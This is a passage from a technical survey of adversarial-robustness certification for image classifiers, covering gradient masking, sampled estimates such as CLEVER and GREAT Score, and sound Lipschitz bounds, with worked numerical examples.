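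The mask is valid only if the attacker can't change the features whose gradient coordinates are set to zero. Erdemir and colleagues also tested PDF malware classifiers against EvadeML, an attack that can add, remove and swap objects in a file, whereas most such attacks only add material. A mask designed for byte padding would not be valid against EvadeML. A mask can also fail when features depend on each other. Their spam data includes the number of accounts a user follows, the number of followers, and the ratio between the two. An evaluator can't treat the ratio as fixed if the spammer can change either number.

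An attacker may be able to change every feature, but some less than others. If feature i has a budget of ε_i, a linear classifier's margin stays positive as long as the sum of |w_i|ε_i is less than the original margin. For weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a margin of 0.5, budgets just under 0.28, 0.56 and 1.67 are safe. Their geometric mean is about 0.64, compared with 0.5 when all the budgets are equal. A feature with a small weight can have a large budget, but changing it can still reduce the margin.

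*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calculates separate budgets like these for neural networks. For one MNIST image, using separate budgets raised the average budget from 0.040 to 0.045 with an ordinary network and from 0.057 to 0.146 with a robust one. The paper's explanation is that robust networks tend to rely on fewer features, so the budgets for the remaining features can grow a lot without the other budgets shrinking much.

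### Inputs the classifier ignores

A fixed mask can also be part of the classifier. Let M be a mask that sets certain inputs to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and let the margin be g(x) = h(Mx) for some network h. By the chain rule, the gradient of g is M∇h(Mx), so its entries for the masked inputs are zero at every x. These zeros are correct, as they were for the pixels that sparse PCA gives no weight.

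The margin must also come from the masked classifier. In the three-input example, setting the first input to zero changes the margin from 0.5 to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The masked classifier therefore predicts the other class, with a radius of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The earlier figure of 1.25 combined the margin of the original classifier with the gradient of the masked one, so it isn't the radius of either classifier.

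Some models have many outputs, such as a label for every pixel, and each output depends on only part of the input, called its receptive field. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) discusses certificates that mask out perturbations outside an output's receptive field. These certificates are valid only if the model is strictly local. Even a weak dependence on distant pixels would invalidate the proof, since many weak effects can add up, as they did in the example with 3,072 inputs.

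Masks can even support a proof when the defender doesn't know which pixels the attacker has changed. *PatchCleanser* (2021) considers attackers who can change everything inside one patch of an image. It classifies the image under many different masks, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. Under that mask, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the attacker can't affect the prediction. If the predictions under different masks conflict, the defence adds second masks to decide which to trust. The theorem guarantees the correct label if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The proof uses no gradients, and it works because it covers all the masks the defence might need.

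### Zeros that exist only in the backward pass

Software computes a network's output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. Most machine-learning libraries let a programmer block the gradient through part of the calculation without changing the output, which PyTorch calls detaching. If the first input in the three-input example is detached, the classifier still computes 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ − 0.5, but the software returns the gradient (0, 0.3, 0.1). The claimed radius is again 1.25, but lowering the first input by 0.84 still changes the prediction.

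This kind of mask is therefore invalid in general. It is harmless if the attacker can't change the detached input, or if the margin is continuous and its true derivative with respect to that input is zero throughout the region. The justification then comes from the threat model or the classifier, not from the backward pass.

Comparing the gradient with small changes in the output can reveal a detached input. Raising the first input by 0.001 raises the margin by 0.0006, even though the gradient entry for that input is zero. The same check can miss a step that rounds its input or keeps only the input's sign, because the output changes only if the test crosses a jump.

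*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) describes a defence that uses the sign function, which sets some of the gradients to zero during the backward pass. The evaluation therefore includes HSJA, an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients, and a version of PGD that replaces the sign function's derivative with a usable approximation.

### Masks that depend on the input

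In some classifiers, the input values determine which inputs are used. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and its margin is the value of whichever has the larger magnitude. At (1.0, −0.9), the margin is 1.0 and the gradient is (1, 0), so dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1.0. But if both inputs fall by slightly more than 0.05, the second has the larger magnitude and the margin becomes about −0.95, so the true radius is 0.05.

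Checking the gradient at other points wouldn't help, because wherever it exists it is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with ℓ1 norm 1. The maximum over any region therefore gives the same wrong radius. The general theorem doesn't apply because the margin jumps from about 0.95 to −0.95 when the selection changes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there.

If the margin doesn't jump when the selection changes, the general theorem gives a valid radius. Let the margin be the smaller of x₁ and 10(x₂ + 1.01). At (1.0, −0.9) these are 1.0 and 1.1, so the gradient is again (1, 0) and the claimed radius is again 1.0, but lowering x₂ by 0.11 brings the margin to zero. This margin is continuous and its steepest slope in the region is 10, so the theorem gives a radius of 0.1, close to the true distance. ReLUs are input-dependent masks that don't cause jumps, because a unit's output is already zero at the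 point where it switches off. The outputs of k-winners-take-all networks, which keep only the k largest activations in a layer, can jump when the selection changes.

An evaluator can treat an input-dependent mask as fixed only within a region where the selection provably stays the same. If a classifier keeps the k inputs with the largest magnitudes, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than half the gap between the kth and (k+1)th largest magnitudes can change the selection. The certified radius is then the smaller of this half-gap and the radius for the fixed mask. In the two-input example, that gives min(0.05, 1.0) = 0.05, which is exact. For a real image, the certified radius may be too small to be useful. An image with 3,072 values and only 256 possible levels has many ties, so the half-gap will often be zero.

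### A defence based on random masks

In *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divided each training image into a grid and blacked out squares at random, with a probability of 3/4 in most experiments. At test time they made 20 randomly masked versions of an image and returned the most common prediction. They reasoned that masking would remove part of any adversarial perturbation. With three quarters of the pixels hidden, the ℓ1 norm of the remaining perturbation is on average a quarter of the original, and by the same reasoning the ℓ2 norm is about half. The ℓ∞ norm usually stays the same, because only one pixel with the maximum change has to survive.

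They first measured how much of an attack's effect remains when part of the perturbation is missing. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and computed perturbations that fooled it. Then they randomly erased part of each perturbation and added the rest to the clean image. For most attacks, they had to erase at least 60% of the perturbation before accuracy improved much.

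This roughly matches the linear calculation. If the gradient entries have similar sizes, erasing a random half of a perturbation halves its effect, so the perturbation still works if it originally lowered the margin by more than twice the amount needed. The main exception in the experiment was the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, which lost its effect sooner. Xu and colleagues suggest that the pixels in its perturbations are more strongly related to one another. Another possible reason is that CW looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its perturbations lower the margin by little more than needed.

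An attacker who knows in advance which pixels will count can do better than this. In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked networks by changing only the pixels that seemed most important to the prediction. They chose these with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of PGD succeeded on 98.6% of images when limited to 40% of the pixels, and on 99.9% when it could change them all. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 83.1% and 89.1%. The networks and budgets differ from those in the 2022 experiment, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But attacks that concentrate on 40% of the pixels from the start are clearly still very effective, and a certificate that dropped those pixels would not cover these attacks.

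The journal version of *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* adds results for masking only in training or only at test time. The table gives accuracy for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 for PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 1 for CW. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because the attacks used only images that the network had classified correctly.

| Random masks | Clean images | Under PGD | Under CW |
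|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 40.3% | 63.1% |
| In training only | 84.7% | 6.1% | 15.9% |
| At test time only | 49.4% | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| In training and at test time | 82.7% | 84.8% | 91.3% |

Training with masks made the network much easier to attack when no masks were applied at test time, so the apparent robustness depends on the test-time masks. Xu and colleagues gave the attacks the trained network's parameters but computed the perturbations without the masks. The last row therefore measures how well perturbations designed for the unmasked network work on the masked vote, not how hard the vote is to attack directly.

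They left a detailed study of adaptive attacks to future work, but expected random masking to help because the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of squares. But an attacker doesn't have to consider every mask. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) discusses Expectation Over Transformation, which strengthens attacks by taking a defence's transformations into account. Here, an attacker would average the gradient over a sample of masks. As the title suggests, persistence can also help an attacker, because each new submission of the same image gets a new set of masks.

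The random masks don't justify dropping any coordinate from a certificate either. Each pixel has a 1/4 chance of surviving each mask, so it has a 99.7% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 versions. The vote therefore depends on every pixel.

### Repairing the bound

An evaluator who wants to drop coordinates that still matter has to put a limit on their effect back into the denominator. Choose a ball of radius R around the image. Let A be a proven upper bound on the norm of the kept part of the gradient throughout the ball, and let B be one for the dropped part. Assuming the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant in the ball, the proof of the general theorem then gives

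g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − A‖δ_K‖_p − B‖δ_D‖_p

for every perturbation in the ball. An ℓ∞ attacker can use the whole budget on both parts, so the certified radius is

r = min( R, g(x)/(A + B) ).

For an ℓ2 attacker, √(A² + B²) replaces A + B. The resulting radius can be slightly smaller than the one from the full gradient, because the kept and dropped parts may reach their largest norms at different points.

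The bounds A and B must both hold over the whole ball. Adding B to the kept norm at the image is enough only if the margin is linear. Dropped entries that are zero at the image can be nonzero elsewhere in the ball, as the earlier ReLU example showed, so their being zero there doesn't justify setting B to zero. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes another example, a "sandwich" in which an input with zero gradient has adversarial regions on both sides.

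One way to obtain B is to bound each gradient entry separately. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) uses an interval of possible values for each input to calculate an upper bound on how much each gradient entry can vary. If entry i can vary by at most c_i, its absolute value anywhere in the region is at most |∂_i g(x)| + c_i. Adding these limits over the dropped coordinates gives a valid B for an ℓ∞ attacker.

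Small overestimates add up over many coordinates. The table uses the earlier linear classifier, which has 3,072 inputs and a margin of 0.05. In this example, the evaluator knows the 100 large weights exactly but has only an upper bound for each of the 2,972 dropped weights, each with a true size of 0.0005.

| Limit on each dropped weight | ℓ∞ radius | In grey levels | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
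| Left out (unsound) | 0.25 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 0.0005 (exact) | 0.030 | 7.6 | 1.48 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.002 | 0.0081 | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 0.0033 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

The 0.002 limit on the dropped weights takes no extra work to find, because the evaluator kept the largest weights and no dropped weight can be larger than the smallest kept one. The limit is valid, but it reduces the ℓ∞ radius to about a quarter of its true value. With a limit of 0.005, the certificate doesn't cover even a change of one grey level.

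For a linear classifier there is little reason to accept this loss, because computing the full norm takes almost no extra effort. For a network, the evaluator has to bound the dropped entries over a whole region, and those bounds may well be loose. Omitting the entries would be a minor error only if they were extremely small. In this example, the dropped weights would have to average less than 0.0000075, or about 1/270 of a kept weight, for the true ℓ∞ radius to be at least 90% of the claimed one.

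## Can gradients sampled near the input replace a proven bound?

Sampled gradients can estimate a robustness radius but can't prove one, because the general theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the image, and a random sample may miss it. Estimates from CLEVER, the best-known sampling method, agree fairly well with attack results on many ordinary networks. But CLEVER can overstate the radius many times over, without warning, when the steep region is small or a layer hides it.

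### How CLEVER works

CLEVER starts with an image, a rival class and a ball of radius R around the image. Weng and colleagues calculate the score in six steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 batch maxima.
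5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and its fitted endpoint serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
6. Divide the margin by this estimate, and if the result is larger than R, return R instead.

For an attacker who will accept any wrong class, the score is the smallest of those computed for each rival class. All the experiments used a sampling radius of R = 5. Each score needs 512,000 gradients, which took between 24 and 74 minutes to compute on a single graphics card of the time for the ImageNet networks tested. Using only 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

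The Weibull step is meant to correct for the samples missing the steepest point. According to extreme value theory, if the rescaled maxima of many independent draws converge to a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint. A standard goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the Weibull fit for at least 93% of images on every network. This is fairly weak support, because the endpoint lies beyond the data, and a distribution can fit the observed maxima well but have the wrong endpoint.

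ReLU networks don't quite meet the conditions of the extreme value theory behind the Weibull fit. Their gradient is constant within each linear piece, so its norm can take only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for networks with one hidden layer. With large enough batches, almost every batch maximum would be the same number, so the maxima would not follow a Weibull distribution. The fit may still be a reasonable approximation when there are very many pieces.

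### Agreement with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the distances at which two attacks found adversarial examples: the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack and an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. Any score above an attack's distance is certainly too large.

On 100 ImageNet images, the ℓ2 score exceeded the CW distance for 0% to 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, depending on the target class, and for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3. No ℓ∞ score exceeded either attack's distance. The remaining scores could still be too high, since a stronger attack might find closer adversarial examples.

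The mean ℓ2 values in the table are less reassuring for some of the smaller networks. The runner-up is the most probable incorrect class.

| Network | Target class | CLEVER score | CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Least likely | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Runner-up | 0.123 | 0.188 |
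| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

In three of the five rows, the mean score is larger than the mean attack distance, so the score must be too large for at least some images. The most interesting case is the bounded ReLU, which stops rising above a fixed value and which other researchers had proposed as a defence. Adding it multiplied the CLEVER score by 2.6, while the CW attack needed a slightly smaller perturbation than before. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that the defence worked. Gradient masking seems a more likely explanation, and the first to test, because a unit at its upper limit passes back a gradient of zero.

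### Where the samples fall

Every sampled norm is the gradient norm at some point in the ball, so the largest one can't exceed the true maximum. If it falls short, dividing the margin by it gives a number larger than the theorem allows. More samples shrink this error but never reverse its direction. The Weibull endpoint lies above the largest batch maximum, which pushes the estimate back towards safety, but no theorem guarantees that it goes far enough. (A score can exceed the theorem's radius and still be below the true distance, because the theorem is itself conservative. This probably helps to explain why most scores passed the comparison with attacks.)

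Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list this kind of estimation under methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as giving a quantitative error tolerance. CLEVER gives no such tolerance for its radius. With 512,000 independent samples, we can say with 95% confidence that at most six millionths of the ball's volume has a steeper slope than the steepest sample. An attacker needs only one point, which may lie in that fraction of the ball.

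The problem gets worse in high dimensions. With 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If R = 5, the chance that a random point in the ball lies within 4.9 of the image is about 10⁻²⁷. Yet the CW attack on the ordinary convolutional network found adversarial examples at mean distances between 0.19 and 0.84, so CLEVER almost never measures a gradient between the image and these examples. Enlarging the ball makes a proven bound more conservative, but it moves CLEVER's samples even farther from the region where the adversarial examples lie.

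Random points also move very little in any one direction, typically about 0.09 here. Let s be the distance an image has moved in one particular direction, and suppose the margin is

m = 0.5 − 10·max(0, s − 0.5).

An attacker can change the prediction by moving slightly more than 0.55 in that direction. CLEVER detects the slope only if a sample has s above 0.5, which happens about once in 70 million draws, so the chance that any of the 512,000 samples does is below 1%. Otherwise, every sampled gradient is zero and the score is 5, about nine times the true distance. With correct slope bounds, the general theorem certifies a radius of 0.5. This margin needs only one ReLU and involves no rounding or numerical error.

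Searching for the steepest point is more efficient than sampling at random. Luo and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to maximise the gradient norm and check the Lipschitz constants they had proved for common activation functions. But the search, like sampling, returns the norm at a point it has visited, so it can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. In the example above, a search starting at a flat point would have no direction to follow, because the norm there is zero and doesn't change.

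### Goodfellow's staircase

The rounding step that Goodfellow puts in front of a vulnerable network g, described earlier, is a staircase:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where c = 255 and "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Every gradient that CLEVER samples from g(h(x)) is then zero, so it returns its cap.

Goodfellow acknowledges that CLEVER is meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and that his staircase has none because it jumps. He therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite, so the theorem applies. If the ramps take up a fraction ρ of each step, their slope is 1/ρ. As ρ shrinks, the chance of sampling a point on a ramp goes to zero while the true Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

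In the last step of his argument, Goodfellow points out that no network running on real hardware strictly satisfies the theorem, because finite precision makes every computed function either constant or change in small jumps. These jumps are usually tiny compared with the margin. Saturation is a more serious problem, because the gradient through a sigmoid unit can round to exactly zero even though the unit still responds to larger changes. Goodfellow calls the result a silent failure, since someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradient has vanished.

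### How narrow the ramps have to be

For a single input, a random point lands on a ramp with probability about ρ. Sampling N images with d inputs each gives N·d chances to land on one, so the probability of seeing any non-zero gradient is at most N·d·ρ.

Goodfellow's illustration uses ρ = 1/5, which would not fool CLEVER on real images. With 3,072 inputs, about 600 coordinates of every sample would be on ramps, where gradient entries would be five times larger than without the staircase. The gradient's ℓ1 norm would stay about the same on average and its ℓ2 norm would grow by a factor of about √5, so CLEVER's radius would be roughly unchanged or smaller.

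The table shows how narrow the ramps must be to keep the chance of detection below 1% with CLEVER's 512,000 samples.

| Data | Inputs d | Largest ramp fraction ρ | Ramp width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The CIFAR-10 ramp is more than two million times narrower, so it would almost always fall between two of these numbers, and the computed function would be the original staircase. Making the ramp as wide as the gap, so that it could contain a representable number, would raise ρ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. About 5% of the samples would then land on a ramp, where the slope is some 66,000 times steeper than in g, and CLEVER would report a tiny radius.

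The continuous counterexample is therefore mathematically correct, but it doesn't work against CLEVER's full sample in 32-bit arithmetic. It works in 64-bit arithmetic, where the CIFAR-10 ramp contains about 220 representable numbers. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, CLEVER still fails on the plain staircase, which works on any hardware, and on the single-ReLU example, whose steep region is wide but lies in a direction that random sampling rarely reaches.

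### The reply from CLEVER's creators

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, where they argued that a surrogate gradient removes Goodfellow's concern. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this technique to attack masked networks. The forward pass applies the staircase h as usual, but the backward pass treats it as the identity, since h(x) is close to x. CLEVER then measures the gradient of the network behind the staircase.

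They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with 100 images. One version reduced each colour channel to three bits, and another compressed the images as JPEGs. With the runner-up class as the target, the mean ℓ2 score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with three-bit colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The scores were no longer inflated, which is what an evaluator would want if the transformations add little real robustness.

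However, the surrogate score isn't a lower bound for the complete classifier, even when the surrogate's slope is known exactly. Three-bit rounding can turn a very small change into a jump of 1/8. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.12, which rounds down to 0, and the margin is 0.1 − u, where u is the rounded value. The margin is 0.1 and the surrogate slope is 1, so the claimed radius is 0.1. Raising the pixel by 0.005, to 0.125, changes the margin to −0.025, so the claimed radius is 20 times too large. Weng and colleagues describe the score as measuring the model's "intrinsic" robustness, which is fair if "intrinsic" refers to the network behind the rounding step.

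The evaluator also has to know which layer to replace. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who do know this, and that it gives a reasonable score unless backpropagation fails. But when software differentiates a staircase function, it returns zero, which is the correct derivative almost everywhere, and reports no failure. When training itself has produced the masking, there may be no separate layer to replace.

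They also reply to the saturation problem that CLEVER uses logits. This avoids a saturated softmax at the output, which caused the zero gradients in the ballot network. It does not avoid saturated sigmoid units inside the network, which Goodfellow's argument also covers. They add that random sampling is likely to escape a small flat region around the image. That seems right for a region much smaller than the ball, but the single-ReLU margin is flat over almost the entire ball and still has an adversarial example nearby.

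The same work proposes a second-order score for networks with smooth activations. Let γ be the margin, b the dual norm of its gradient at the image, and a the largest curvature in the ball. The radius is

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a,

again capped at R. For the earlier margin 1 − x − x², where γ = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, this gives 0.618, the exact distance. For real networks, though, Weng and colleagues estimated a by sampling too, so a sharp bend that the samples miss makes the radius too large. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score averaged 0.026 with the runner-up as the target, compared with 0.024 for ordinary CLEVER. With random targets it was lower, 0.036 against 0.049. All these averages were well below the CW distances of 0.101 and 0.264, but neither score has a proof behind it.

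### GREAT Score

GREAT Score doesn't use gradients. It multiplies the gap between the top two probabilities by √(π/2) and averages the result over generated images. Li and colleagues say that their result is a certified radius and that CLEVER's is not. A staircase can't inflate GREAT Score by hiding gradients, but an overconfident output layer can.

The proof of GREAT Score's guarantee misapplies a fact about Gaussian smoothing. If a function has values between 0 and 1, averaging it over standard Gaussian noise added to its input gives a function with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π). Dividing by this constant produces the guarantee's factor of √(π/2). In GREAT Score, the noise is the random code from which the generator makes an image, so the smoothing fact limits how much the average can change when the code shifts. The proof applies the same limit to a perturbation of the finished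 image, which doesn't follow. A generator that returned the same image for every code would provide no smoothing, and the classifier's confidence could then fall arbitrarily steeply as that image changed.

The proof also adds the same perturbation to every generated image, but a real attacker can choose a different one for each. The theorem is stated for the deployed classifier, averaged over generated images, but the proof doesn't establish the theorem for that classifier. The smoothing fact would apply to a different classifier that averaged its outputs over noisy copies of each image. The noise would need a standard deviation of 1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which would obscure most pictures.

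Li and colleagues' own results contradict the scores as radii for individual images. They rated 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and calibrated the softmax temperature so that the scores ranked the models in much the same order as CW distances did. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the model they call Rebuffi_extra, 87.2% of the generated images survived. The other 12.8% have an adversarial example within 0.5 or were misclassified to begin with. No score can exceed 1.253, so if every score were a valid radius, the mean could be at most

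0.872 × 1.253 + 0.128 × 0.5 = 1.157.

The calibrated mean was 1.216. The same calculation gives a contradiction for ten of the 17 models, but it doesn't refute the claim about the mean distance, because some images may be farther than 1.253 from any adversarial example.

GREAT Score is more defensible as a way to rank models. It took at most 0.04 seconds per image, while AutoAttack took 3.6 to 61 seconds. After calibration, its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation depends heavily on the output layer. With a softmax alone, it was −0.50 even at the best temperature, so the score tended to reverse RobustBench's order.

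Li and colleagues also used the score to compare six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on faces with glasses. They checked this on one service with Square Attack, and its accuracy under attack was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without. This result supports using the score to find groups for which a classifier is less robust, which doesn't require a certified radius.

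### Scores for each class

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) extend the method by averaging the scores separately for each class. They call the class averages certified because the individual scores are supposed to be, but they give no new proof that the individual scores are certified. If those scores aren't valid radii, averaging them by class doesn't make them valid.

The proven limit covers only sampling error. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, every measured class average is within 0.069 of its true value with 95% confidence. This does not bound the distance to an adversarial example. Even if all the individual scores were correct, a class average would not guarantee that every image in the class is robust, since some images could have a score of zero.

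Shah and colleagues also replace the attack-based calibration. They choose the temperature at which ranking the models by score comes closest to ranking them by accuracy on clean images, which does not directly measure distances to adversarial examples. The table compares the mean scores for four of the same CIFAR-10 models under the two methods. The two groups used different sets of images, which explains some of the smaller differences.

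| Model | GREAT Score, uncalibrated | GREAT Score, calibrated | GF-Score, uncalibrated | GF-Score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.507 | 1.216 | 0.465 | 0.330 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.569 | 1.199 | 0.488 | 0.304 |
| Wu2020 | 0.128 | 1.110 | 0.105 | 0.173 |
| Ding2020 | 0.112 | 0.909 | 0.086 | 0.235 |

Calibration changes no predictions, so it can't change the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Yet one calibration method multiplies the mean score for Wu2020 by almost nine, and the other multiplies it by 1.6. The mean score for Rebuffi_extra rises with one method and falls with the other. Shah and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose when a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A loose bound would be too small but still safe, whereas an overconfident model can make this score larger than the true distance.

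The class averages may still help an auditor choose which classes to examine. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, which is plausible given how similar the two look in small photographs. An auditor would have to attack the cat images, or bound the classifier's slope around each one, to find out how far they are from being misclassified.

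## How can the gradient be bounded over a whole region, and what does masking do to such bounds?

A sound method uses the network's weights to calculate a number that the gradient norm can't exceed anywhere in the region. The fastest method multiplies together one norm per layer, while the most precise may have to consider every combination of ReLUs that the attacker can switch on or off. These bounds are often too large to certify a useful radius. Masking tends to make them larger, which weakens the certificates without making them false. Separately, rounding errors can make a correct proof false for the program that actually runs.

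### Multiplying the layer norms

A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs and two ReLU units, and its margin is

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2.

At the input (0.5, 0.3), the ReLUs receive 0.8 and 0.2, so both are on and the margin is 0.4. While both stay on, the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.2, which reaches zero when x₂ falls by 0.2. No smaller ℓ∞ perturbation changes the prediction, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.2.

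The simplest bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) calls this bound "atomic". For an ℓ∞ attacker, a linear layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second has the single row (1, −1), so each has a factor of 2. A ReLU never stretches a perturbation, so its factor is 1. The product is 4, and the certified radius is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

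That is half the true distance, because the two layers can't reach their worst cases at the same time. The margin would fall at a rate of 4 only if the first unit's input fell as fast as possible while the second's rose as fast as possible, but the first change requires x₁ to decrease and the second requires it to increase. In a deep network, the bound can loosen this way at every layer, and the errors multiply.

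The advantage is cost. The evaluator calculates the product once, and it then covers every possible input, so the certificate needs no cap R.

### Finding out which ReLUs can switch

A local bound can be smaller than a global one because many ReLUs can't switch within a small ball. Jordan and Dimakis (2021) describe the calculation in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* as two passes through the network. The forward pass finds the range of values each unit can receive, and the backward pass uses these ranges to find the possible gradients.

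In the small network, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size R changes each unit's input by at most 2R. The first unit's input therefore stays between 0.8 − 2R and 0.8 + 2R, and the second's between 0.2 − 2R and 0.2 + 2R. Neither unit can switch off up to R = 0.1, so the gradient is exactly (0, 2) throughout the ball of that radius. But the general theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1, because the slope bound covers only that ball.

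For a slightly larger ball, the second unit may switch off. Let s be its derivative, anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (on). The gradient is

(1, 1) + s·(−1, 1).

The gradient's first entry lies between 0 and 1 and its second between 1 and 2, so the interval bound on the ℓ1 norm is 3. With R = 0.4/3, the certified radius is 0.133.

The true norm never reaches 3, because the first entry is 1 only when s = 0 and the second is 2 only when s = 1. The intervals don't capture this connection. Jordan and Dimakis keep more of it by using zonotopes, which are sets formed by adding line segments together. Here the zonotope is the segment from (1, 1) to (0, 2), and no point on it has an ℓ1 norm above 2. Finding the largest ℓ1 norm in a big zonotope is hard, so they bound it with a linear program that they can solve in time proportional to its size. They used the method on image generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10,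 which have thousands of outputs, too many for most other methods.

### The semidefinite bound

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* bounds the gradient of any network with one hidden layer. As *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* sets it out, the method ignores which ReLU patterns are possible near a particular image and lets every unit's derivative take any value from 0 to 1. It then looks for the derivatives s, and a sign t for each input, that maximise

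tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s,

where W holds the first layer's weights and v the second's. This maximum is the largest ℓ1 norm the gradient could have. In the small network it is 2, which happens to be exact.

For large networks this maximum is too hard to compute, so the method relaxes the problem. It rescales s to run from −1 to 1, as t does, then replaces each number with a vector of length at most 1 and each product of two numbers with a dot product. Ordinary numbers are a special case of vectors, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original and is still a valid upper bound. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. For the small network, the relaxed maximum is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which certifies a radius of 0.166.

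The program depends only on the weights, so the evaluator solves it once for each pair of classes. With 500 hidden units and ten MNIST digits, each of the 45 programs took about ten minutes, for a total of roughly eight hours. Larger networks need further shortcuts. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a relaxation based on random subspaces and reports that it tightened a certified Lipschitz bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58.

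### Exact computation

An integer program can find the exact local Lipschitz constant by using a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that can switch on or off within the region. For R = 0.2, the small network has only two possible activation patterns. The gradient is (0, 2) when both units are on and (1, 1) when only the first is on. Both gradients have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the certified radius is 0.2, which equals the true distance.

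Fifty units that can switch could produce 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers rule out many without checking each one, but Jordan and Dimakis note that the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and that even approximating the answer is hard. Exact computation is therefore practical only for small networks.

| Method | Bound on the gradient's ℓ1 norm | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
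| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.10 | One norm per layer, once |
| Intervals | 3 | 0.13 | A forward and a backward pass per image |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41 | 0.17 | One program per pair of classes |
| Integer program | 2 | 0.20 | Up to exponential in the number of ReLUs that can switch, per image |

The interval method and the semidefinite program, which rank in the middle here, can change places. If the constant in the margin were −0.4 instead of −0.2, the margin would be 0.2 and the true distance 0.1. Neither ReLU can switch within that distance, so the interval method would certify the full 0.1, while the semidefinite program would still certify only 0.083.

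### What masking does to a sound bound

As long as the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant, masking can't make a sound method certify too large a radius. The general theorem relies on an upper bound on the gradient norm over the whole region, rather than on the gradient at the image. A valid bound must therefore cover any steep slope between the image and an adversarial example, however flat the margin is at the image.

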